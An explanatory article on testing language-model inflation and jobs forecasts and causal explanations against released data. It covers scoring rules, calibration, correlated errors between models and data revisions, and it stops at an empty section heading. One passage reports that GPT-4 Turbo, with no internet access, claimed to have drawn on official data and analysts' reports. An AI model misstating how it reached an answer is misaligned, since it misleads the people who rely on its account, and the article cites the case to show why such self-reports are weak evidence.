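# Testing language-model forecasts and causal explanations against economic data and other observed outcomes

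## Forecasts, causal attributions and the outcomes they can be checked against

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in response to a request. People ask such models what inflation will be next month and why prices rose last month. Testing the answers means comparing them with something people later observed, such as a published price index, an election result or the outcome of an experiment. This mostly requires care when the answer is a forecast, but a causal claim is harder to test because part of what it asserts is never observed.

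In an invented example, an analyst asks a language model in early May for the US consumer price inflation rate for April, the percentage change in consumer prices from a year earlier. The March rate was 2.5%. The model's answer gives a forecast of 2.9%, an 80% chance of a figure between 2.6% and 3.2%, and higher energy prices as the main reason for the rise. A week later, the statistical agency publishes an April rate of 3.1%.

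The forecast was 0.2 percentage points too low, and the range contained the outcome. Anyone can check both facts against the release, whatever they believe about how the economy works. The release does not settle the claim about energy. To judge that claim, the analyst would need to know what inflation would have been in April if energy prices had not risen, and no agency publishes that number because nobody observed an April without the rise. Even a perfect forecast would not have settled the claim, because the model could have predicted 3.1% exactly in a month when energy added little and rents accounted for most of the inflation.

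### What a model brings to a forecast

A language model's forecasts draw on what it learned from its training text, including past inflation figures, commentary on them, textbook economics and other people's forecasts. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing, and it can be hard to pin down even for a well-known model. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff as April 2023 in one place and December 2023 in another. A model estimating a month's inflation a year or more after its cutoff has outdated information about the economy, unless someone supplies newer facts in the request or connects the model to a web search.

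Researchers have tested models both with and without web access. Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for inflation forecasts every hour for more than a year, without internet access. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, also queried their four models hourly, but let them search the web whenever their output called for it. A score from the second design reflects the combined performance of the model and the search tool, and depends on what was online at that hour.

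### Indicators, nowcasts and surprises

An indicator is a published statistic on the economy, such as GDP growth, the unemployment rate or, in the analyst's case, the consumer price index (CPI). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the CPI from prices collected from about 22,000 shops and other businesses and 6,000 housing units in 75 urban areas, according to the technical note in its *Consumer Price Index* (2026). It weights each kind of good by its share of household spending.

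April was already over when the analyst asked the question. Shoppers had paid the prices, and only the compiled figure was missing. A nowcast is an estimate for the current or just-ended period, made before the official release. Zhao and colleagues asked for estimates of March 2026 inflation from the end of March until the release on April 10. Forecasting a month that has not begun is a different task because the events that will determine the result have not happened yet. Alam and colleagues asked for both in a single request covering the current month and each of the next twelve.

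Professional economists also make nowcasts, and the consensus is the median of a panel of their forecasts shortly before a release. Zhao and colleagues used the consensus from Bloomberg, a financial data company that gathers around 80 estimates for the most closely followed indicators. Suppose the consensus for April was 3.0%. The surprise is the released value minus the consensus, here 3.1 − 3.0 = +0.1 points. It measures the economists' error, not the model's, which was 0.2 points. The model's forecast of 2.9% did well compared with a naive guess that April would repeat March's 2.5%, but badly compared with the consensus, because it implied that inflation would be lower than economists expected when it was actually higher.

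### Two ways to score a forecast

For forecasts that consist of a number, the usual measure is the mean squared error. Take each released value *y*, subtract the forecast *ŷ*, square the difference, and average over the *T* forecasts:

MSE = (1/*T*) Σ (*y* − *ŷ*)²

The April forecast contributes 0.2² = 0.04. If the model misses by 0.1 and 0.3 points in the next two months, its mean squared error over the three is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09) / 3 ≈ 0.047. Squaring removes the sign, so misses above and below cannot cancel. It also gives large misses more weight, so an error of 0.4 points adds four times as much as an error of 0.2. Because squared percentage points are an awkward unit, people often take the square root, here about 0.22 points.

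Other forecasts are probabilities. Suppose the analyst had also asked how likely it was that April's figure would exceed 3.0%, and the model had answered 30%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Inflation did exceed 3.0%, so this forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the model also gave 80% to an event that happened and 10% to one that did not, its average over the three forecasts is (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.18. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

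The Brier score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau who introduced it for rain forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores for a yes-or-no event run from 0 to 2 and are double those given here. He wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs, and the squared gap has this property. Someone who believes that an event has a 30% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Rounding the chance down to zero to sound decisive would worsen the expected score to 0.30.

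The stated range of 2.6% to 3.2% needs a separate rule, because a forecaster can always make a range wide enough to include the outcome.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

The 80% attached to that range is also a claim, and one month cannot test it. The outcome fell inside the range, but it could also have done so if the correct probability had been 60% or 99%. Testing the 80% requires a long series of such ranges, to see whether about eight in ten contain the released value. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities or ranges and observed frequencies. Brier examined it by sorting 85 rain forecasts into five bands by stated probability and comparing each band with how often it rained.

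A well-calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Brier noted that the most useful forecasts are those near 0 and 1, provided that the events happen about as often as forecast.

Economists also use "calibration" to mean choosing a model's parameters so that the model fits data. Zhao and colleagues use "calibrated" in this sense to describe a formula that predicts the movement of share prices around a release as a coefficient times the surprise. The coefficient is estimated from a long run of past releases and then held fixed. The formula gives no probability that could be compared with a frequency. From here on, "calibration" means the match between probabilities and frequencies, and "fitting" means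 the economist's procedure.

### Why a release cannot settle the claim about energy

The last part of the model's answer is a causal attribution, a statement that a given factor produced some or all of an observed change. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland, drawing on work by Donald Rubin, defines the effect of a cause on a single unit *u*, such as a patient, a school pupil or a plot of land, as the difference between two outcomes, *Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*𝒸(*u*). *Y*ₜ(*u*) is the outcome if the unit is exposed to the cause, and *Y*𝒸(*u*) is the outcome if it is exposed to some alternative. Anyone who makes a causal attribution is therefore making a claim about this difference. Since a unit undergoes only one of the two exposures, nobody can observe both outcomes, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference.

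In the example, the unit is the US economy in April, and the first term is the published inflation rate of 3.1%. The second term is what inflation would have been that month without the rise in energy prices. If it is 2.6%, energy accounts for 0.5 of the 0.6 percentage points by which inflation rose from March, and the model was right. If it is 3.0%, energy accounts for 0.1 points, and the model was wrong. The agency publishes 3.1% in both cases, so the published figure can't be used to tell whether the model was right.

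A second difficulty is that, under Holland's definition, an effect is always relative to an alternative. "Energy is the main reason" leaves open whether energy prices would otherwise have stayed flat, fallen, or risen at their usual seasonal pace, and the size of the effect depends on which alternative is used. Establishing that energy is the main reason also requires the same calculation for rents, food, wages and other possible contributors.

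The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports how much energy contributed to inflation, but that figure is an accounting share and doesn't show what caused prices to rise. In its release for April 2026, the Bureau reported that consumer prices had risen 0.6% in a month, that the energy index had risen 3.8%, and that energy accounted for over forty percent of the increase. Energy makes up 7.09% of the index, so it contributed about 0.27 of the 0.6 points (0.0709 × 3.8). This share counts only what households paid directly for fuel, electricity and gas. Air fares rose 2.8% that month, and if more expensive jet fuel caused some of that rise, that part is counted outside energy. If households that spent more on fuel bought less of other things and so held those prices down, the share leaves that out too. Nor does it show why energy prices rose. An interruption of supply and a boom in demand can both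 add 0.27 points, but if the reason was a boom in demand, it would be odd to call energy the cause of the increase.

The breakdown can still count against an attribution. If energy prices had fallen in April, the model's claim would have been very hard to defend.

Holland describes two general ways to gain causal knowledge. One is to assume that a unit would behave today as it did at another time, which is how people know that a switch turns on a light. The other is to expose some units to the cause and others to the alternative, then compare their average outcomes, as in a randomized trial. Both rest on assumptions that the data cannot fully test, and neither works very well for a single month in one economy. Tests of causal statements therefore need a substitute for the unobserved outcome, either economists' separate estimates of what drove past movements or the results of experiments.

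### Two questions that "why" can ask

An explanation of why a model forecast 2.9% inflation can be about what moved inflation or what moved the forecast, and these can differ. If the model found a news story about petrol prices through web search and raised its estimate from 2.6% to 2.9% as a result, then energy news explains the forecast, even if energy had little effect on consumer prices. If energy did drive inflation but the model took its 2.9% from a bank's published forecast, then an explanation that cites energy is right about the economy but doesn't describe how the model got the number.

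Hourly forecasts can help answer the second question, because a researcher can look for the event that preceded a jump. On April 8, 2026, the estimate of March inflation by OpenAI's GPT-5 rose within a few hours. Zhao and colleagues point to two publications in that window: a government report of shrinking petrol stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting that mentioned inflation risks. Both would push an estimate upwards, so the timing alone does not show how much each contributed.

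The model's own account of how it reached a figure is weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues collected thousands of the short rationales that GPT-5 gave with its figures. They treat these as self-reports, which describe a procedure but don't establish what produced the number. The first reply that Alam and colleagues collected, on May 13, 2024, supports this caution. It put inflation for the month at 2.9% and listed as "information sources" the official price data, government and Federal Reserve policy, international institutions and financial firms' analyses. That model had no internet connection, so it could not have consulted these sources for its answer.

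The question about the forecast is the easier of the two to investigate by experiment. A researcher can give the same model the same request with and without the petrol story, repeat each version many times because answers vary from run to run, and compare the averages. This comes close to observing both of Holland's outcomes, which nobody can do for the US economy. Below, "causal attribution" means a claim about the indicator unless the text says that it concerns the forecast.

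### The steps of a test

The first step in a test is to record the statement and the time, in wording precise enough that no one can dispute its meaning later. "Inflation" alone is too vague, because for April 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a monthly rise of 0.6% with seasonal adjustment, a monthly rise of 0.9% without it, and a twelve-month rise of 3.8%. To avoid such ambiguity, Zhao and colleagues specified the unit, the comparison period and the exact index in every request. For the claim about energy, the record should also include the alternative against which the model measures the effect.

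Next, the tester chooses which published value will count as the outcome, and as of what date, because agencies revise many of their series after the first release. The tester has to do this before computing the scores, because otherwise they could choose the value that improves them.

The third step is to exclude leakage, meaning any route by which information about the outcome reaches the model before it forecasts. In a live test, the tester records the forecasts before the outcome exists. The analyst's question in early May met that standard if no early copy of the figure was circulating. In a retrospective test (economists say "pseudo out-of-sample"), the outcome is already known, and the tester asks the model to forecast as of an earlier date. If the analyst had waited until August and told the model to imagine that it was early May, the 3.1% might have been in its training text or available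 through a search, and an instruction to ignore it would have been hard to enforce.

The tester then scores the forecasts, but the scores become informative only after many data releases. If they reveal a consistent error, the tester can correct for it. If forecasts have run 0.2 points too low for two years, for example, the tester might add 0.2 to the next one. Adjusting forecasts by a rule fitted to earlier errors is called recalibration, and the rule has to be tested on forecasts that were not used to fit it.

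After fifty scored months, the analyst has good grounds for saying how far this model's next inflation nowcast is likely to miss, if the request and the tools stay the same. The grounds are weaker for a newer version of the model, for another country, or for a price shock unlike any in those fifty months. They are weaker still for the model's explanation about energy. The model may have given a reason every month, but the analyst scored only the numbers against the releases, and it would take separate evidence to show whether skill with the numbers carries over to the reasons.

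## Why agreement between models does not show that they are right

An analyst who can't check the claim about energy against a data release might ask ten models the same question. If nine name energy as the main reason for April's inflation, the claim looks better supported than when one model made it. This is evidence from agreement, meaning how closely answers match across models, repeated runs or human judges, measured without reference to the outcome. Agreement adds less support if the models tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten learned from the same commentary that wrongly blamed energy, most would name energy anyway.

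Numerical forecasts are the easiest place to study the problem, because researchers can measure their errors.

### The error of an average

Suppose that *n* models forecast inflation every month. Each model's error has a standard deviation of *s*, and none of them runs too high or too low in the long run. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two models. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss together by the same amount. The error of the average forecast is the average of the *n* errors, so its variance is the sum of *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², divided by *n*²:

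Variance = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Adding models shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. With ten models, *s* = 0.5 percentage points and *r* = 0.8, the variance is 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.02) = 0.205, so the average is typically off by about 0.45 points, compared with 0.5 for a single model. Even a thousand models would leave a typical error of about 0.45 points. If the errors were independent, the average of ten models would typically be off by only 0.16 points.

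In early May the analyst sees only the ten forecasts, whose standard deviation is about *s*√(1 − *r*) = 0.22 points. Someone who treats them as independent estimates divides this by √10 and reports a standard error of 0.07 points. If the average forecast is 2.9%, that implies a 95% range of roughly 2.76% to 3.04%, which excludes April's 3.1%. But the true standard error is 0.45 points, more than six times as large, so a miss of 0.2 points is not unusual.

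We cannot tell from the forecasts alone which case applies. Ten models with independent errors of 0.22 points would produce forecasts with the same spread, and their average really would be off by about 0.07 points.

An identity from the theory of combined forecasts makes the same point for a single question. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, state it for probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ with average *p̄* and an outcome *y* of 0 or 1:

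(*p̄* − *y*)² = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*)² − (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²

How closely models agree does not show how accurate their average forecast is. Suppose three models give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%. The variance of their forecasts is about 0.007 whether or not the event happens, but the squared error of their average is 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The average's squared error equals the models' mean squared error minus this variance, so the variance measures only how much better the average does than a typical model.

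### Measurements of shared error

Researchers can measure shared error on multiple-choice tests by taking the questions that two models both get wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong option. Questions that both models get right are left out because correct answers always match. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to two public collections of test answers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In the first, which covers 71 models and questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. In the second, which covers 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. One pair of models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both erred, although no public information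 links the two models.

Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure. If this trend continues, better models will agree more often, both because they will be right more often and because more of their remaining mistakes will be the same.

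A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked plausible.

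Forecasting inflation does not involve choosing from a list with attractive wrong options, so these results may overstate the problem for numerical forecasts. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million numerical answers from 15 openly available models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. They split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied from run to run. The common part accounted for about 91% of the error variance in the median model.

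The variance formula above implies that *n* forecasts are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At *r* = 0.91, thirty answers from one model count as 1.1. Answers from different models correlated at 0.59, so thirty of those would count as about 1.7. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had no common error. The same limit applies to the hourly forecasts that Alam and colleagues collected from GPT-4 Turbo. Averaging them over a day removes the variation between runs but not the model's underlying error about that month.

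Fortuna and Bertalanič also let groups of models revise their answers after seeing one another's. Three rounds of this debate reduced the spread within groups by 93% but left the common error practically unchanged, so agreement was a misleading measure of the debate's success. The models were small by current standards, and the questions concerned existing quantities, so the exact figures may not carry over to forecasts by the strongest models.

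*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The errors of two models correlated at 0.77 on average, but this figure exaggerates what the models have in common, because each error is the stated probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models. Two forecasters who each picked probabilities at random between 30% and 70% would share no beliefs about the events, yet their errors would correlate at about 0.95 if half of the events happened. Better evidence that the models share errors is that all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts does not remove this bias.

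Conventional forecasting models also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines COVID-19 forecasts from 28 conventional models, submitted to a US public-health project. Averaging the forecasts cut the error by 34%, but would have cut it by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent.

### One model in 2,368 roles

People who want varied opinions from a single model often ask it to play different characters. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, tried this with the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters. They gave 2,368 fictional biographies of economic experts to GPT-4o and had it complete 50 rounds of the survey, from 2013 to 2025, as each expert. Every request included the bank's latest press release and recent economic data.

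The table shows the results, in percentage points, for forecasts of the following year. The spread is the standard deviation across forecasters in a typical round. The error is how far the panel's median forecast missed on average in the rounds from 2013 to 2023.

| Indicator | Spread, GPT-4o | Spread, human panel | Error, GPT-4o | Error, human panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
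| Inflation without energy, food, alcohol and tobacco | 0.045 | 0.242 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GDP growth | 0.048 | 0.257 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.046 | 0.296 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The forecasts from GPT-4o's characters were spread about one-sixth as widely as the human experts' forecasts, but the two groups' medians were about equally accurate. For inflation, the error in GPT-4o's median was more than twenty times the spread of its forecasts. The experts' spread was also much smaller than their error, at 0.24 points compared with 1.00. Giving the characters biographies made no measurable difference to accuracy when compared with 100 forecasts per round made without them.

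All of these forecasts came from one model, so the narrow spread shows how little GPT-4o responded to its role, not how much models from different companies would differ. Most of the rounds in the table also precede GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff of October 2023, so leakage is possible. In six later rounds, the model missed next-year inflation by an average of 0.13 points and the panel by 0.19, but six rounds are too few to rank them.

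### Contradictions between forecasts

A tester can also check whether one model's answers to logically related questions agree. Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the next US presidential election. Someone who used these probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if the named party wins would pay $1.20 for one ticket on each party. At most one ticket pays out, so the seller keeps at least $0.20, a guaranteed profit that economists call arbitrage.

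Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a contradiction by the largest profit that a trader could guarantee against the model. They assume a market whose prices move as people trade, which makes the profit smaller than in the ticket example. For an event with stated probability *p* and its opposite with stated probability *q*, the profit is

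*V* = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

This value is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For 60% and 60%, it is about 0.04. The researchers counted a pair as contradictory if the value was 0.01 or more, which is roughly the value for 50% and 60%. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, gave contradictory forecasts for 58% of the event-and-opposite pairs drawn from forecasting sites.

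The method covers ten kinds of logical relation, including one for conditional probabilities. If a model gives a 50% chance to an interest-rate cut, and a 40% chance to rising unemployment if the cut happens, it must give a 20% chance to both happening. Across forecasters built on eight models from 2024, the size of contradictions of this kind correlated strongly with the Brier score (higher is worse), at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that contradicted themselves more tended to forecast slightly better. Combining all ten checks gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49.

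Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of this correlation may arise because stronger models are both more consistent and better informed. They also adjusted the forecasts of a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more accurate.

A contradiction proves that something is wrong before anyone knows the outcome. In the election example, at least one of the two probabilities must be too high, although the check can't identify which. But consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A model that gives one party a 90% chance and the other 10% passes the check whoever wins, and a model that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks without using any information about the questions.

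### Agreement with people

Researchers often compare a model's answers with a survey of people. A close match shows that the model agrees with the people surveyed, but people can be wrong too, so a model can appear to pass the test even when its answers are wrong.

The economist Leland Bybee had a model read newspaper articles and state expectations about the economy, then compared them with human survey answers. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with a small Google model and 14 economic variables. For 13 of them, the correlations with survey answers were broadly in line with Bybee's. The exception was the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. During the 2008 financial crisis, the model predicted that the rate would rise, while professional forecasters expected it to fall. The model attributed the rise to investors'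 flight to safety and did not account for the central bank's rate cuts. The researchers found this mistake because the model's forecast disagreed with the human ones.

In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Anne Hansen and colleagues built characters from the backgrounds of real participants in the US survey. Iadisernia and Camassa report that the simulated and human forecasts were about equally accurate. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) reports that the simulated forecasts were visibly more alike than the human ones in most quarters and for most variables.

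Graham and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to answer as a particular company's finance chief on a particular date, rating their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They compared 6,075 of these answers with what the finance chiefs had told a survey between 2002 and 2025. The model's answers averaged 56.6 and the finance chiefs' averaged 60.1. In a typical quarter, the model's answers were 75% as spread out as the human ones. This figure was only 26% for people answering the survey for the first time, and it rose to 90% when the model also received the person's earlier answers. The researchers state that they aimed to match the finance chiefs' stated expectations, not what later happened to the economy.

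For the first quarter of 2020, the researchers told the model to use nothing published after February 14, weeks before the pandemic brought down the world economy. Neither the model nor the human forecasters became less optimistic than in previous quarters. The model therefore simulated the survey successfully, and its continued optimism suggests that it didn't use later information. But both the model and the forecasters failed to anticipate the downturn.

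A model that matches a survey has about the same error as the survey. If its inflation forecast is within 0.1 percentage points of a survey median that misses by 1.0, the model misses by between 0.9 and 1.1. Agreement is reassuring when the survey has a good record, as the consensus shortly before a data release may have. But a model that always matches the consensus can't help predict how the released figure will differ from it.

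Models may also resemble people because they learned people's mistakes. In Spiro's data from before the launch of ChatGPT, models tended to overestimate or underestimate events on the same topics as human forecasters did. This is weak evidence, because the correlation of 0.87 was based on only five topics and disappeared in later data.

Human judgement is sometimes the best reference available, as when researchers label the mistakes pupils make in conversations with maths tutors. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared three models' labels for such mistakes with labels that human raters had settled on after discussion. The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the human labels, and more than the human raters had agreed with one another before their discussion. The models' errors tended to be in the same direction, so a user who saw only their agreement would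 have thought the labels were more accurate than they were.

### Averages, disagreement and missing outcomes

Asking several models can still improve a forecast. By the identity above, the squared error of an average forecast can't exceed the average squared error of its members, and it is smaller when the members' errors differ. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) combined the probabilities of 15 models on 94 questions that resolved after all of the models' knowledge cutoffs. Two formulas that gave the models unequal weights achieved better Brier scores than any single model or simple average. Douven had fitted the weights to 160 earlier questions with known outcomes, so the gain came from the models' track records as well as from the number of models.

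The choice of models matters more than the number. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, searched for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. They scored forecasts on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding xAI's Grok 4 lowered the best score by 1.7 points, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others. The researchers picked the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

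*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model, and that giving each member different evidence prevented herding.

Models that agree may also be right. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models gave such similar forecasts for 104 football matches that averaging them improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. The best model, forecasting two hours before kick-off with access to current information, still did about as well as the bookmakers' closing odds. The forecasts were probably similar partly because the models used the same good information.

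Disagreement between forecasts is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of accuracy. Since a squared error can't be negative, the identity implies that the forecasts' mean squared error is at least as large as their variance. If ten inflation forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, their root-mean-square error is at least 0.6 points, whatever figure the statistical agency publishes. A wide spread is therefore a good reason to withhold a forecast or look for more evidence. A small spread, however, doesn't limit how large the error can be. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) applies this approach to reasoning problems, using the share of models that give an answer as a measure of confidence, so that a system can decline to answer when the models split. Its analysis predicts that the method works only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. Where past outcomes exist, a tester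 can check whether narrow spreads have gone with small errors.

Sometimes the outcomes needed to check a forecast are not available yet. In *Experimenting with Large Language Models for Inflation Forecasting in Colombia*, Garavito-Acosta, Martinez-Rivera and colleagues (2026) at Colombia's central bank collected daily live forecasts of the country's inflation over the next 24 months from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Too few of those months had passed to evaluate accuracy, so they compared the forecasts with survey expectations. They found that the versions with the most information followed a broadly similar path, above the bank's 3% target throughout. This comparison could have exposed a badly implausible forecast, but the researchers left the evaluation of accuracy until more outcomes are available.

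No later data release will settle the claim about energy. Methods such as peer prediction score answers against other answers, but shared errors are a problem for these too. If nine out of ten models name energy, the analyst can at least rule out that the answer was an accident of a single run. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if the models had worked from different sources, for example some from price data and others from company reports. Ten models that searched the web in the same week of May probably found many of the same articles.

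## Choosing the outcome: releases, revisions and missing data

Many indicators have more than one published value, so anyone checking a forecast has to decide which value to treat as the outcome. In *The Employment Situation* (2025), its monthly jobs report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced on June 6, 2025 that US payroll employment had risen by 139,000 in May. On August 1, the bureau cut that figure to 19,000. A forecast of 60,000 would have been 79,000 too low by the first figure and 41,000 too high by the second.

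### From survey to published figure

Payroll employment is the number of jobs at US employers outside farming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 119,000 businesses and government agencies each month, which account for about 26% of these jobs, according to the technical note in *The Employment Situation* (2026). The reference period, or the time a figure describes, is the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. Severe storms hit large parts of the country in January 2026, but mostly after that pay period, and the Bureau found no discernible effect on national employment. A forecaster who foresaw the storms and lowered the January payroll forecast because of them would have adjusted for an effect that the Bureau did not find.

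Payroll figures count jobs, so a person with two employers appears twice. The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of about 60,000 households, which counts each person once and includes the self-employed. The statement "employment rose in May" can therefore be true by one survey and false by the other.

The Bureau revises its first payroll estimate in each of the next two months, as late reports arrive from employers and it recalculates the seasonal adjustment. This adjustment removes the usual pattern for the time of year, such as shops hiring before Christmas. Statisticians estimate that pattern from the surrounding months and years, so new data can change the adjusted figure for an earlier month. Bloomberg's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025) attributes the downward revisions for May and June 2025, nearly 260,000 jobs in total, partly to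 seasonal adjustment and partly to what economists described as a wider trend of low response rates.

Once a year, the Bureau also replaces its survey estimate for March with a nearly complete count. About 97% of the jobs in this count come from the tax records that employers file for unemployment insurance, according to *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks*. Let *D* be the count minus the survey estimate. The Bureau assumes that the error built up steadily since the previous March, so it adds *kD*/12 to the employment level in the *k*th month after that March. Each monthly change then shifts by *D*/12. For March 2025, *D* was −862,000 before seasonal adjustment, which lowered the change in each of the twelve months ending that March by about 72,000 jobs. This revision was 0.5% of employment, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous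 ten years.

For months after March, the Bureau starts from the corrected level and applies the changes the survey measured, along with new estimates for businesses that opened or closed. The February 2026 benchmark therefore barely affected the job gain for May 2025, which went from 19,000 to 13,000. But together with new seasonal factors, it turned a gain of 111,000 jobs in January 2025 into a loss of 48,000. Recorded job growth for all of 2025 fell from 584,000 to 181,000.

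The figure of 13,000 for May 2025 is not final either. In August 2026, the Bureau put *D* for March 2026 at −79,000 in its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026). By the same arithmetic, this would lower the change for May 2025 by about another 7,000. The preliminary figure may also change. A year earlier, the *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) gave −911,000, and the final figure was −862,000.

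Some revisions come from changes in definition or classification. With the 2018 benchmark, the Bureau moved about 336,000 jobs from "wholesale trade agents and brokers" to other industries and rebuilt most of the affected series back to 1990. An accurate forecast made for that industry before the change would look badly wrong when compared with the rebuilt series.

US GDP goes through similar stages. The Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes three estimates for each quarter, about one, two and three months after the quarter ends. It revises several past years each autumn and changes definitions less often. In 2013, for example, it began to count spending on research and development as investment, which raised the recorded level of GDP for past decades. The headline growth rate is annualized, meaning it shows how much GDP would grow in a year at the quarter's pace. Growth of 0.5%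 in a quarter appears as about 2.0%.

Twelve-month consumer price inflation, the figure in the analyst's April example, is much less subject to revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it from the index without seasonal adjustment, which it does not normally revise.

### First release or later value

A vintage is a data series as it stood on a given date. The table shows four vintages of the monthly change in US payroll employment, in thousands.

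| Month | June 6, 2025 | July 2025 | August 1, 2025 | February 11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 147 | 158 | 158 | 108 |
| May 2025 | 139 | 144 | 19 | 13 |
| June 2025 | – | 147 | 14 | −20 |
| July 2025 | – | – | 73 | 64 |

The choice of vintage can change which of two forecasters did better. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Employment Growth Eases in May, While Earnings Improve* (2025) reports that forecasters in one survey expected a rise of 125,000. Against the first release, the survey forecast was off by 14,000 and the forecast of 60,000 by 79,000. Against the August figure, the survey forecast was off by 106,000 and the forecast of 60,000 by 41,000. Any value below 92,500, the midpoint between the two forecasts, is closer to 60,000 than to 125,000.

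A forecast meant to help someone trade should be scored against the first release, because traders act on that number within minutes and the consensus is a forecast of it. The 19,000 figure was not available to them in June. The first release also comes out quickly and is easy to check. Zhao and colleagues score each nowcast against the official release.

The first release of monthly payroll figures contains a lot of noise. In August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics said that a monthly change in payrolls had to be about 136,000 to be statistically significant. The first figure for May barely passed that threshold, and sampling error alone could explain a gap of 79,000 between a correct estimate of job growth and the first release.

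A later value is better for testing a judgement about the economy, such as a claim that hiring had almost stopped by May 2025. The tester should fix the vintage in advance, for example the third monthly estimate or the value after the first annual benchmark. Using "the latest available data" means that older forecasts are scored against benchmarked values and recent ones are not, and the scores can change whenever someone recalculates them. But the benchmarked value for May 2025 came eight months after the first release, and a long wait gives the agency more time to change a definition in a way the forecaster could not have foreseen.

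The best forecast can also depend on the vintage. To minimize expected squared error, a forecaster should state the expected value of the outcome. If they expect revisions to average zero, this is the same for the first release and the benchmarked value. But if they had good evidence that the survey was overstating job growth by 70,000 a month, their best forecast might be 140,000 for the first release and 70,000 for the benchmarked value. Asking a language model only for "payroll growth" leaves unclear which of these it should forecast. If both matter, the tester can ask for two forecasts and score each against its own outcome.

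### Archives of old values

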